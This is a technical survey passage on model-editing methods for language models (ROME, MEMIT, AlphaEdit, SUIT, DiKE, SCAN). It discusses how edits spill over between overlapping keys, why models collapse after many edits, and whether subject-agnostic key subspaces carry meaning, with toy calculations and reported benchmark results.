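Each score compares two answers, so a model that can no longer tell them apart would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT are not far above that. AlphaEdit scores much higher, but it still loses about a quarter of the original specificity. The result also depends on the model, since MEMIT kept an efficacy of 98.6% in the same test on GPT-J.

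### Finding the new value

All three methods must find v* by optimisation before they can compute Δ. Meng and colleagues freeze the weights and replace the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector. They then use gradient descent to adjust this vector so that "Apple" becomes more probable after "Chrome was developed by", averaged over random prefixes. They also apply the penalty mentioned earlier for changing the continuations of "Chrome is a". MEMIT and AlphaEdit instead optimise one vector, δ, which they add to the residual stream at the last edited layer, and then divide it among the edited layers.

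The search can return any vector that produces the answer, whether or not it resembles the value the model computes for a real Apple product. The vector can also fit the search conditions too closely. Park and Jo found that edits to diffusion language models worked for one-token answers but got much worse for longer ones. The search had used only prompts with the whole answer masked, but the model generates a long answer through states in which some tokens are already filled in. Including such states in the search largely fixed the problem.

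Park and colleagues point out that AlphaEdit restricts Δ but leaves k and v* unrestricted. The spill-over is always a multiple of the residual r, so a residual that is large or points in the wrong direction does more damage at any given overlap. Their own method restricts both vectors, and it restricts the key by removing the component that many subjects share.

### How much do real keys overlap?

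Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the spill-over that ROME's formula predicts. For an edit to subject i, the fraction of the change that reaches subject j is

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

This is the earlier overlap formula applied to keys whitened by C^(−1/2). Unlike the angles between raw keys, p does not depend on the scale of individual neurons.

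Hu and colleagues computed p for all pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of 11 models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some large ones. The distribution of p had a sharper peak at zero in larger models. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while those between raw keys did not.

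The peak at zero is weak evidence about how models organise knowledge, because whitening alone could produce it, as with the concept directions discussed earlier. The large overlaps are more informative. In the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap of 1.00, so an edit that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00.

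Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning; for example, both Vladimirs are native Russian speakers. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair probably end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP takes only the current token as input, and two names with the same last token have exactly the same key there. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the layers that editing methods usually change, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name.

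Hu and colleagues call any overlap between whitened keys "knowledge superposition". This is broader than the usual meaning of superposition, because two keys that share a "browser" feature also overlap, even if the model has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. Their measurements show that keys overlap, but not whether the overlap comes from shared features or from interference between different ones.

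### Collapse after many edits

Small overlaps add up. If edits 1 to n have residuals r₁ to rₙ, Hu and colleagues' derivation gives the total change in an unrelated subject's value as

p(k₁, kⱼ)r₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)r₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)rₙ

They conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits and is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. But linear growth requires the interference terms to point in similar directions. With 2,000 edits, equally large residuals and an overlap of 0.01 each, the terms add up to 20 times the size of a single edit if they all point the same way, but typically only 0.45 times if their directions are random.

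Some evidence suggests that shared directions matter. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that keep working over long sequences of edits and found that they all normalise the gradients used to compute each update. The editors subtract a running average, which removes any direction the gradients share, and rescale the rest. Performance collapsed without this step in runs of up to 20,000 edits. When the gradients were normalised, making earlier edits first improved later ones, which Ma and colleagues attribute to more accurate running statistics.

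In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers edited GPT-J one fact at a time. Specificity declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, and new ROME edits kept succeeding until the model suddenly broke. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links such failures to the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, which are the input-output patterns a matrix responds to most strongly. In Llama 3 8B, general abilities depend heavily on these directions, which repeated edits gradually corrupt.

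A single ROME edit can also make a model collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which one edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 69 to as much as 26,085. The denominator of ROME's update, (C⁻¹k)·k, contains the same key twice, but the code used one key averaged over prefixes and another from the subject alone. When a one-token subject opened the prompt, these keys differed so much that the denominator averaged 0.04 instead of 9.60, which made the update very large.

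Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, but the edits then took effect in only 5% of these cases in GPT-2 XL. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts raised this rate to 100%. A subject can therefore have very different keys in different positions, and an edit made using one key may not work for the others.

### Why AlphaEdit's guarantee fails

AlphaEdit is designed to leave existing values unchanged, but Liu, Liu and Li (2026) show in *BetaEdit* that it does so only approximately. Ordinary keys use every direction at least a little, but AlphaEdit's cut-off treats small eigenvalues as zero, so each edit changes existing values slightly. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, these changes accumulated and often exceeded those caused by MEMIT. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the projection is computed from a finite sample of keys, so it cannot cover all of the model's knowledge.

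Liu and colleagues also argue that protecting the keys of earlier edits helps to preserve general abilities because it keeps the total change in the weights smaller. When a new key overlaps with an old one, the protection stops the new update from writing along the shared direction again. Their proof assumes that no two updates oppose each other. Protecting randomly chosen keys also reduced the weight change somewhat, but made the edits less successful. *BetaEdit* protects both old and edited keys inside AlphaEdit's projection, and Liu and colleagues report that it still works after 10,000 edits.

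In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 edits efficacy fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, no better than chance. At 10,000 edits it rose to 98% in GPT-J and 69% in Llama 3 8B. They could not explain this rise, which may be an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

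AlphaEdit also did badly on Gemma 2 2B, with an efficacy of 45% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies after the MLP. This step rescales the value before it reaches the residual stream, so the edit doesn't add the value that the method calculated.

Edits of different kinds leave even fewer directions free. Liang and colleagues edited models on five domains in turn, including facts, safety behaviour and sentiment classification. Each domain's keys leave many directions free, but an update that preserves several domains must use directions that are free in all of them. If one domain used only the first axis of the toy key space and another only the second, just the third would remain free. Models edited with AlphaEdit performed worse on earlier domains as later ones were added, and some pairs of domains interfered far more than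 others.

Standard editing scores can miss a collapse in a model's general ability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three of them fell to roughly chance level on MMLU, including AlphaEdit on a Qwen model and MEMIT on Mistral, yet all the edits still succeeded and specificity looked normal. MEMIT on Qwen kept an MMLU score of 0.61, so no method was consistently safer. The researchers estimated MEMIT's C₀ from fewer keys than in its published setting, which may have weakened its protection.

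## How are key and value vectors split into subject-specific and subject-agnostic parts?

SUIT (Subspace Knowledge Edit), Park and colleagues' method, keeps AlphaEdit's update formula but restricts the key and value vectors used in it. It removes the part of the key that many subjects share, and it lets the value change only along two directions learned for each edit. The terms "subject-specific" and "subject-agnostic" apply only to the key.

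### The argument from the hypothesis

Park and colleagues argue that if the linear representation hypothesis holds, the key and value for "Chrome" are sums of features, only some of which matter when an edit changes the developer from Google to Apple. They list being a proper noun and being a web browser among the irrelevant features. An edit that uses the whole key also relies on these features, so it affects other subjects that share them. Using only the relevant features should do less damage.

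The linear representation hypothesis doesn't include a way to find the relevant features, so the method needs two more assumptions. The first is that features common to many subjects lie along the directions that subjects' keys use most. The second is that two directions are enough to replace one answer with another. Either could be false even if every feature had its own direction. The method could also work if the hypothesis were false, because reducing the overlap between keys reduces spill-over, whether or not the removed part is meaningful.

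### Removing the shared part of the key

Park and colleagues take 10,000 subjects from ParaRel, a dataset of facts derived from Wikidata, and compute a key for each one in every layer they plan to edit. For each layer, they put these keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and compute its singular value decomposition:

K = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are orthogonal directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of keys. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, where σᵢ² is the sum of the squared dot products of all the keys with uᵢ. Adding up all the σᵢ² gives the total energy. The subject-agnostic subspace is the span of the first m directions, where m is the smallest number for which

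σ₁² + … + σₘ² ≥ τ · (total energy)

If the largest squared singular values were 30, 20 and 15 out of a total of 100, a threshold τ of 0.4 would select two directions and a threshold of 0.6 would select three. Park and colleagues use 0.4 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B. With the selected directions as the columns of Uₘ, the subject-specific part of a key is

k′ = k − UₘUₘᵀk

Suppose that all 10,000 subjects activate the first neuron at 10, as in the earlier keys for Chrome, (10, 1, 0), and Firefox, (10, 0, 1), and that their activations on the other two neurons are small, uncorrelated and zero on average. The first singular direction is then (1, 0, 0), which holds about 99% of the energy and so is the only direction selected at either threshold. Subtracting each key's component along it leaves (0, 1, 0) for Chrome and (0, 0, 1) for Firefox.

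The model itself still produces the whole key when it reads "Chrome", so the edit has to work on k as well as on k′. It does, because the removed part is orthogonal to k′ and therefore k′·k = k′·k′. The simplest edit built from k′ is

Δ = r k′ᵀ / (k′·k′)

This is the earlier update with u = k′. It applies the full intended change to Chrome's whole key and none of it to Firefox, which received 99% of the change when the edit used the whole key.

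But the spill-over vanishes only because Chrome and Firefox share nothing except what all subjects share. Suppose a fourth neuron fires at 2 for browsers and at 0 for nearly everything else, so the keys are (10, 1, 0, 2) and (10, 0, 1, 2). Few of the 10,000 subjects are browsers, so this neuron contributes little energy and the method leaves it in the subject-specific part. The subject-specific parts are now (0, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 2), and Firefox receives 4/5 (80%) of the change. Park and colleagues give "is a web browser" as an example of a feature that should not affect an edit. Their procedure would remove "is a proper noun" if that feature has a high-energy direction, but it probably would not remove "is a web browser".

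The procedure also doesn't match their definition of the subject-agnostic subspace. They define it as the subspace where keys vary little between subjects, but energy measures how large the keys are along a direction, not how much they vary. If half the keys had a component of 10 along some direction and the other half had −10, the energy would be the same as if all of them had 10. The method would remove the direction in both cases, even though in the first case the direction separates the subjects into two groups.

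AlphaEdit's projection also removes the first axis in this example, and SUIT applies that projection too because it reuses AlphaEdit's formula. But SUIT's own filter is based only on subjects' last tokens and removes the directions with the most energy there, while AlphaEdit's is based on a sample of Wikipedia keys. A direction that is common across subjects but rare in ordinary text could therefore pass AlphaEdit's filter but not SUIT's.

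AlphaEdit's formula also includes a term that keeps updates small. If we ignore AlphaEdit's projection and earlier edits, this term scales the change that reaches Chrome by (k′·k′)/(k′·k′ + 10) in Park and colleagues' settings, so the edit gets weaker as the remaining key k′ gets shorter. A high threshold can therefore make edits fail simply because little of the key is left, even if the removed part had nothing to do with the fact.

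Computing the keys for five layers of Llama 3 8B took about 98 minutes on one A100 GPU, and the decompositions took two more minutes. This has to be done only once per model. The resulting subspace depends on the sample of subjects. The subspace from 10,000 subjects had an average canonical correlation of 0.81 with the subspace from all 25,799 available subjects (1 would mean the same subspace), and one from 500 subjects had only 0.35. Using all the subjects raised specificity from 74.2% to 77.2% and lowered generalisation from 90.3% to 88.6%.

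### Swapping two components of the value

Like MEMIT and AlphaEdit, SUIT optimises one vector that it adds to the residual stream h at the subject's last token. The older methods let the vector point in any direction and use penalties to keep it small and to preserve how the model continues "Chrome is a". SUIT drops both penalties and restricts the vector's form instead.

Park and colleagues look for two unit vectors, w₁ for the new answer and w₂ for the old one. They then swap how far h extends along each:

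δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁) w₁ + (h·w₁ − h·w₂) w₂

Suppose w₁ = (1, 0, 0) stands for "Apple", w₂ = (0, 1, 0) stands for "Google", and h = (1, 5, 2) at the end of "Chrome". Then

δ′ = (5 − 1) w₁ + (1 − 5) w₂ = (4, −4, 0)

and the new residual stream is (5, 1, 2). The Apple component now has the old strength of the Google component and the reverse. The third component, which might hold the release date, stays the same.

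The swap is exact only if w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal. If their dot product were 0.3, each component would move only 70% of the way. Gradient descent therefore looks for the pair that minimises

−log P("Apple" after "Chrome was developed by") + λ(w₁·w₂)²

with λ = 0.3. When the two vectors are orthogonal, the swap amounts to a reflection, so it leaves the length of h unchanged. An unrestricted vector has no such limit, which is one reason the older methods need a penalty on its size.

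This step splits the value vector according to relevance to the answer, not by subject. It doesn't compute what the value vectors of many subjects have in common. It also learns new directions for each edit, so the "Google" direction for Chrome may differ from the one for Android.

The researchers also chose the names of the two directions; training doesn't determine them. The formula simplifies to δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂), and swapping w₁ and w₂ changes neither it nor the objective. The objective also has no separate term for "Google". Training can therefore find a useful line, w₁ − w₂, along which to move h without making one end represent Apple and the other Google. In Park and colleagues' Chrome example, each component raised the score of "Apple" and lowered that of "Google".

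Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, give a formula that shows why it can help to restrict both vectors. They write each edit as Δ = r qᵀ, where r is the residual and q depends only on the keys. The overlap between the weight changes for two edits a and b is then

(r_a·r_b)(q_a·q_b)

The product is zero if either factor is zero, so a method can separate edits through their residuals, their keys or both. Chen and colleagues use the residuals, adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of r's entries. This pushes most entries towards zero and makes two edits less likely to change the same ones. But the residual stream has no special set of axes, so a residual with few nonzero entries does not necessarily involve few features.

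Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, remove a shared part on the value side, much as SUIT does for keys. They run the model on statements with the old and the new answer and take the difference between the final vectors. From this difference, they subtract its projection onto the main directions of variation among prompts that have the same pattern but concern unrelated facts. They then train a small added network to move the subject's vectors accordingly, leaving the model's weights unchanged. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, specificity was 83.1%, compared with 67.3% for AlphaEdit. On zsRE, specificity was slightly lower than AlphaEdit's (29.9% versus 32.0%).

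### How well do SUIT's edits work?

Park and colleagues use a stricter test than most editing papers. They count an answer as correct only if every token of the right answer is the model's most probable prediction, whereas the usual CounterFact scores only compare the probabilities of two answers. They also keep only facts that the model answered correctly before editing, so specificity starts at 100%. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with edits made in batches of 100.

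| Edits | Test | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Exact answer | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | Exact answer | SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | Preferred answer | AlphaEdit | 99.7% | 94.1% | 72.7% |
| 1,000 | Preferred answer | SUIT | 100.0% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| 5,000 | Exact answer | AlphaEdit | 89.7% | 69.4% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 | Exact answer | SUIT | 95.8% | 58.2% | 19.5% |
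| 5,000 | Preferred answer | AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 92.9% | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | Preferred answer | SUIT | 99.0% | 89.0% | 83.2% |

After 1,000 edits, SUIT's advantage in specificity is large on the strict test and moderate on the usual one. AlphaEdit's 31.0% on the strict test is lower than earlier results mainly because the test is stricter. On the usual test, AlphaEdit scored 72.7% here, close to the 69.0% that Suresh and Hariharan measured after 2,000 edits. SUIT also had higher strict specificity than AlphaEdit in GPT-J (67.7% vs. 49.0%) and Qwen2.5 7B (72.3% vs. 43.4%).

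Making the 1,000 edits one at a time is harder, because the weights then change 1,000 times instead of ten. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT scored zero on all three measures, and AlphaEdit's specificity fell to 16.5%, while SUIT's was still 71.9%.

Park and colleagues chose the threshold τ by its scores in the same CounterFact setting, which favours SUIT a little. This can't explain the results for GPT-J and Qwen, where every threshold they tried gave higher specificity than AlphaEdit. Without any new tuning, SUIT also had higher specificity than AlphaEdit after 500 edits in Llama 2 13B (81.7% compared with 68.4%), although its efficacy was lower (95.0% compared with 98.4%).

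At 5,000 edits, most of the advantage on the strict test is gone. SUIT preserved the exact answer to only 19.5% of neighbouring questions, although the model still preferred the old answer to the edit's new one in 83.2% of cases. For more than 60% of these questions, the model must usually be giving some third answer, and comparing only the old and new answers does not measure this damage. SUIT's edits also carried over to paraphrases less often than AlphaEdit's. Llama's scores on six general language benchmarks held up better under SUIT than under AlphaEdit over the 5,000 edits. After 1,000 edits the two methods had been almost level, averaging 63.0 for SUIT and 62.2 for AlphaEdit, compared with 63.4 before editing.

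The strict test couldn't use the listed answers on zsRE. The prompts are questions, and models often reply with a full sentence instead of the listed answer, so only 144 of 19,086 items would have passed the filter for known facts in Llama. Park and colleagues instead checked whether the first four tokens of the model's reply were the same as before editing. This check also counts a harmless rewording as damage. After 1,000 edits, these tokens were unchanged for 39.8% of neighbouring questions under SUIT and 18.3% under AlphaEdit. SUIT again had slightly higher efficacy (95.2% against 93.5%) and lower generalisation (85.7% against 88.7%).

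These specificity tests ask about other subjects. RippleEdits, a benchmark for the wider consequences of an edit, also asks about the edited subject. Park and colleagues ran it with 100 single edits about popular subjects:

| RippleEdits test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Two-step questions that start from the edited fact | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
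| The same fact under another name for the subject | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other facts about the subject | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

SUIT did better than AlphaEdit on logical consequences but worse at preserving other facts about the same subject. A test of only 100 edits is too small to be confident in either difference, but the method's design would suggest the second. Making the key more specific to Chrome keeps the edit from affecting Firefox but doesn't protect Chrome's release date, because the key at "rome" is the same for both questions about Chrome. Only the restriction on the value can protect the release date, and SUIT has dropped the penalty meant to preserve other information about the subject.

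### Separating facts about one subject

In a preliminary test on Llama 3 8B, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that existing editing methods damaged other facts about the edited subject more than facts about unrelated subjects. To address this, they introduced DiKE in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*. DiKE uses the question being asked to split the subject's vector into two parts. One is meant to hold the fact to be edited, and the other the rest of what the model knows about the subject.

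A trained network computes the split. Let h_s be the residual stream at the subject's last token and h_r the residual stream at the end of the prompt, which reflects the relation. The network computes two parts and a reconstruction:

z_related = GELU(W₁h_s + W₂h_r)

z_unrelated = GELU(W₃h_s + W₄h_r)

ĥ_s = W₅z_related + W₆z_unrelated

GELU is another smooth function similar to ReLU, and training adjusts all six matrices to satisfy three objectives:

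1. **The parts should differ.** Each part should resemble its own subject's vector more than it resembles other subjects' vectors or the other part.
2. **The parts should work in the model.** With z_related in place of h_s, the model should still complete "Chrome was developed by" with "Google". With z_unrelated in its place, the model should still answer questions about Chrome's other attributes.
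3. **The parts should be complete.** The reconstruction ĥ_s should be close to h_s.

The second objective ties the parts to facts that the model can output, whereas SUIT decomposes keys without using the model's output. But the second objective rewards each part only for what it contains. Nothing directly penalises z_unrelated for also containing "Google", and two vectors can hold the same information even when they point in different directions.

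To make an edit, Zhang and colleagues optimise a change to z_related until the model answers "Apple", then combine the two parts to get the new value. They also want z_unrelated to stay the same. Adding this condition to MEMIT's objective leads to the update

Δ = (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹ Δ_MEMIT

The extra matrix multiplies MEMIT's update from the left, so it filters what the edit adds to a value. It leaves the update unchanged along directions that W₃ maps to zero and shrinks it along the others. If one of W₃'s singular values is 3, for example, the update shrinks to a tenth of its size along the corresponding direction. AlphaEdit's projection and SUIT's subtraction act on the key side, where they determine which subjects receive the change.

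Because the derivation leaves out the GELU, the relation's contribution, W₄h_r, cancels. The filter is therefore the same matrix whether the edit concerns Chrome's developer or its release date, even though the network was designed to split the subject differently for each relation.

Zhang and colleagues built FINE-KED, a benchmark of 3,085 edits, each paired with another fact about the same subject. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly about the other fact.

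| Method | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 87.6% | 80.9% |
| ROME | 50.3% | 53.0% |
| MEMIT | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| MEMIT with extra facts about the subject as constraints | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| DiKE | 71.3% | 70.6% |

DiKE preserved more than any other method while making at least 99% of the edits successfully in both models. Giving MEMIT a list of other facts about the subject to preserve achieves about half of DiKE's gain over MEMIT without disentangling. However, someone has to write that list for every edit, whereas DiKE's network needs training only once. The network also seems to generalise to new subjects, since only 1.4% of the subjects in FINE-KED appeared in its training data.

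On CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects, DiKE's specificity was 82.8% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 78.5% for AlphaEdit, and the two methods had equal specificity in GPT-J. Neither DiKE's experiments nor SUIT's include the other method. DiKE needs facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object. Even with DiKE, Llama lost about ten percentage points on other facts about the edited subject.

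### Choosing sparse features at the subject

SUIT and DiKE compute their own parts of a vector. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, instead take features from public transcoders, the sparse networks that imitate an MLP, and select those that matter for the fact. For "Chrome was developed by", the method works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record every active transcoder feature, at every token and layer.
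2. Estimate how much each feature affects each later feature and the score of "Google", by multiplying its activation by a gradient.
3. Add up the direct and indirect effects. If A is the matrix of direct effects, A² gives the effects through one intermediate feature, and the total over paths of every length is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
4. Discard weak connections and keep the remaining features that are active at the subject's last token.
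5. Adjust the output vectors of these features until the model answers "Apple", and store the changes.

For each new prompt, SCAN selects features in the same way and compares them with the stored sets. If the overlap is large enough, it adds the stored change to the model's activations without changing the weights.

The fourth step matters because many features that contribute to an answer are general. The prompts "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of" should both lead to "Dutch". Liu and colleagues found that both prompts activate a feature in layer 19 whose output vector promotes "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic", and another in layer 24 that promotes "Korean" and "Japanese". These features represent languages in general, so changing them to edit one man's mother tongue would also affect other people's. Neither feature is active anywhere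 in either man's name.

Liu and colleagues tested this selection on 1,000 CounterFact cases in Qwen3 8B. They measured overlap as the number of features two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. When they counted all the selected features, an edit prompt overlapped slightly less with its paraphrases (0.26) than with prompts about other subjects (0.30), so overlap didn't distinguish paraphrases from prompts about other subjects. When they counted only the features active at the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.59 with paraphrases and 0.16 with prompts about other subjects.

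After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3.1 8B, SCAN scored 100% on efficacy, 86.7% on generalisation and 95.1% on specificity. AlphaEdit scored 97.7%, 39.6% and 45.9% in the same test. SCAN also preserved the model's scores on six general benchmarks after 3,000 edits, while with MEMIT they fell towards zero after 2,000.

SCAN's specificity is not directly comparable with SUIT's, because SCAN looks up each edit before applying it. A prompt that doesn't match a stored set runs on the original model, so edits can't spill over to it. GRACE, an older method that also looks up its edits, had a specificity of 99.8% in the same test but a generalisation of only 1%. SCAN's much higher generalisation is stronger evidence than its specificity that its features are useful, because they still match the subject when the wording changes.

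When the subject comes first, the transcoder features active at its last token don't depend on which fact the prompt is about. They are the same at "rome" for "Chrome was developed by" and "Chrome was released in", so only the estimate of which features matter for the answer can distinguish the two prompts. The CounterFact specificity tests don't measure how well the estimate does this, because their prompts are about other subjects. A single selected feature need not be specific to Chrome. A "web browser" feature would also be active at the last token of "Firefox", so only the combination of features identifies the subject.

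## Are the separated parts semantic features?

Park and colleagues take SUIT's better scores as evidence that it finds the features that matter for an edit. But SUIT also reduces the overlap between keys, which would limit the damage to other subjects even if the removed part had no meaning.

### What a successful edit can show

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and checking that the behaviour changes. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), this test alone does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the behaviour can be changed only there, or whether editing somewhere else would work better.

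In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted language model alignment methods to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one example where the evidence for a location had looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. They studied model components rather than subspaces of a key, but the same reasoning applies to SUIT.

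An edit can also succeed without replacing the stored fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a single binary mask over the weights that ROME and MEMIT change. The mask reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones, even though each edit concerned a different fact. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. The mask worked by removing excessive attention in later layers, which suggests that the edits had suppressed the old knowledge instead of overwriting it. If SUIT's edits rely on the same mechanism, which the paper did not test, their success is weak evidence about any feature of Chrome or Google.

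### Large is not the same as constant

As noted earlier, SUIT selects directions by energy, not by how little subjects' keys vary along them. For N subjects, the energy per subject along a direction uᵢ is

σᵢ²/N = (average of k·uᵢ)² + (variance of k·uᵢ)

The selected directions are therefore subject-agnostic only if the average dominates. Two sets of four keys show why editing scores can't reveal whether it does:

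Set A: (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1), (10, 0, −1)

Set B: (5, 1, 0), (5, −1, 0), (−5, 0, 1), (−5, 0, −1)

In set A, the first coordinate is the same for every subject. In set B, it separates two categories, which could be browsers and cities. It holds 99% of the energy in A and 96% in B, so SUIT removes it from both. The remaining vectors are then identical in the two sets:

(0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, −1)

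Suppose we edit the first subject in each set with the simplest formula. If the edit uses the whole key, the last two subjects receive 99% of the change in set A and −96% in set B, where the minus sign means their values move the opposite way. If it uses only the remaining part, the last two subjects receive no change in either set, while the second subject receives a full-sized change with the sign reversed in both. The last two subjects benefit almost equally whether SUIT has removed a constant or the feature that best distinguishes the subjects.

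Singular directions can also mix features, even if every key is a sum of features. Suppose half the subjects have a feature in the direction (1, 0) and the other half have one in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The direction with the most energy is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them, and it holds 80% of the energy. Removing it leaves (0.2, −0.4) for one group and (−0.2, 0.4) for the other. Neither the removed direction nor the remainders match either feature. The decomposition always returns orthogonal directions, but features in superposition are not exactly orthogonal.

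### How agnostic is the removed part?

To check the split, Park and colleagues computed keys in Llama 3 8B for 5,000 subjects each from CounterFact and zsRE. On CounterFact, the variance across subjects was 5.27 in the subject-specific part and 2.04 in the subject-agnostic part, and on zsRE it was 5.94 and 1.33. They consider this consistent with their hypothesis.

But these are totals, and the specific part has far more directions. Park and colleagues plot how energy accumulates but don't state how many directions SUIT removes. Their method does imply an upper limit. The 10,000 keys span at most 10,000 directions, so when these are sorted from most energy to least, the first 4,000 must hold at least 40% of the energy. With a threshold of 0.4, SUIT therefore removes at most 4,000 of the key's 14,336 directions and keeps at least 10,336. Even at that limit, the removed directions would vary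 as much on average as the kept ones, about 0.0005 each on CounterFact. SUIT probably removes far fewer than 4,000, because the limit assumes that all directions have equal energy. If it removed 100, each would vary about 55 times as much on average as a kept one.

They also compare the effect of changing the subject with the effect of changing the text before it. For example, "In the news article" might become "During the committee meeting" while the subject stays the same. The table shows the average squared distance between the resulting keys over 1,000 combinations.

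| | Subject-agnostic part | Subject-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preceding text changes | 0.42 | 2.79 |
| Only the subject changes | 4.52 | 18.09 |
| Second row divided by first | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Gap after adjusting for length | 0.36 | 0.80 |

A subject-agnostic part would hardly change with the subject. The part labeled agnostic changes about 11 times as much with the subject as with the preceding text, a higher ratio than in the specific part. Park and colleagues focus on the difference between the two changes, which is smaller in the agnostic part. It is still smaller after they adjust for length by dividing each squared distance by the sum of the two vectors' squared lengths. On this scale, identical vectors score 0 and orthogonal ones score 1.

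Park and colleagues do not estimate how much of the agnostic part is the same for all subjects, but we can do so from these numbers. The gap in the agnostic part was 4.52 − 0.42, or about 4.1, before the adjustment and 0.36 after it, so the squared lengths of two agnostic parts add up to about 4.1/0.36 ≈ 11.4. The squared distance between two subjects, 4.52, is about 40% of that total. This is the share of the energy that distinguishes subjects, and the other 60% is common to all of them. In the specific part, only about 5% is common. These figures are rough because the calculation treats an average of ratios as a ratio of averages. The estimate suggests that SUIT removes most of what subjects have in common, together with about a fifth of the differences between them.

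### Less overlap would be enough

The same numbers show how much the split should reduce spill-over if the meaning of the parts plays no role. For any two vectors,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b

Two subjects' agnostic parts therefore have an average dot product of about (11.4 − 4.5)/2 ≈ 3.4, and their specific parts about 0.5. The average squared lengths of the agnostic and specific parts are about 5.7 and 9.6, respectively. Under the simplest formula, another random subject would receive (3.4 + 0.5)/(5.7 + 9.6), or about 26%, of the change if the edit used whole keys, and 0.5/9.6, or about 5%, if it used only the specific parts. This roughly fivefold reduction follows from geometry alone, whatever the removed directions represent. The percentages are not predictions of SUIT's spill-over, because the actual update also includes AlphaEdit's projection.

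There is a precedent from word embeddings. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, subtracted the average vector from all the embeddings and then removed a few dominant directions. The results improved on word similarity, analogies, text classification and other tasks, in several languages. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to vectors from pretrained language models:

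1. Compute the average vector and subtract it from every vector.
2. Find the directions along which the centred vectors vary most.
3. Remove the first few of these directions from every vector.

Many of these tasks compare words by cosine similarity, which a large shared component can dominate. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but this falls to zero without their first coordinate. Because the average is subtracted first, the directions removed in the third step are those along which words differ most. Removing dominant directions can therefore help even when words' components along them vary, so an improvement doesn't show that those components were constant across words.

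Park and colleagues also measured how much of an edit's effect comes from the agnostic part of the key. For a weight change Δ, they divided the squared length of Δ times the agnostic part by the squared length of Δ times the whole key. The results for layer 4, the first edited layer, were:

| Prompts | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 28% | 46% | 0.35% |
| Paraphrases | 29% | 47% | 0.39% |
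| Neighbouring subjects | 68% | 81% | 2.0% |

SUIT's low figures largely follow from its construction. It builds the update from a vector orthogonal to the agnostic subspace, so with the simplest formula the agnostic part's share of the effect would be exactly zero. The same would be true of a random subspace if SUIT had removed that instead. AlphaEdit's figures are more informative. The agnostic part accounts for 81% of AlphaEdit's effect on neighbouring subjects but only 46% of its effect on the edited fact. Chrome's neighbours therefore seem to overlap with Chrome mainly in this part, which is why removing it helps. These figures are good evidence of where the keys overlap, but they don't show what the overlap means.

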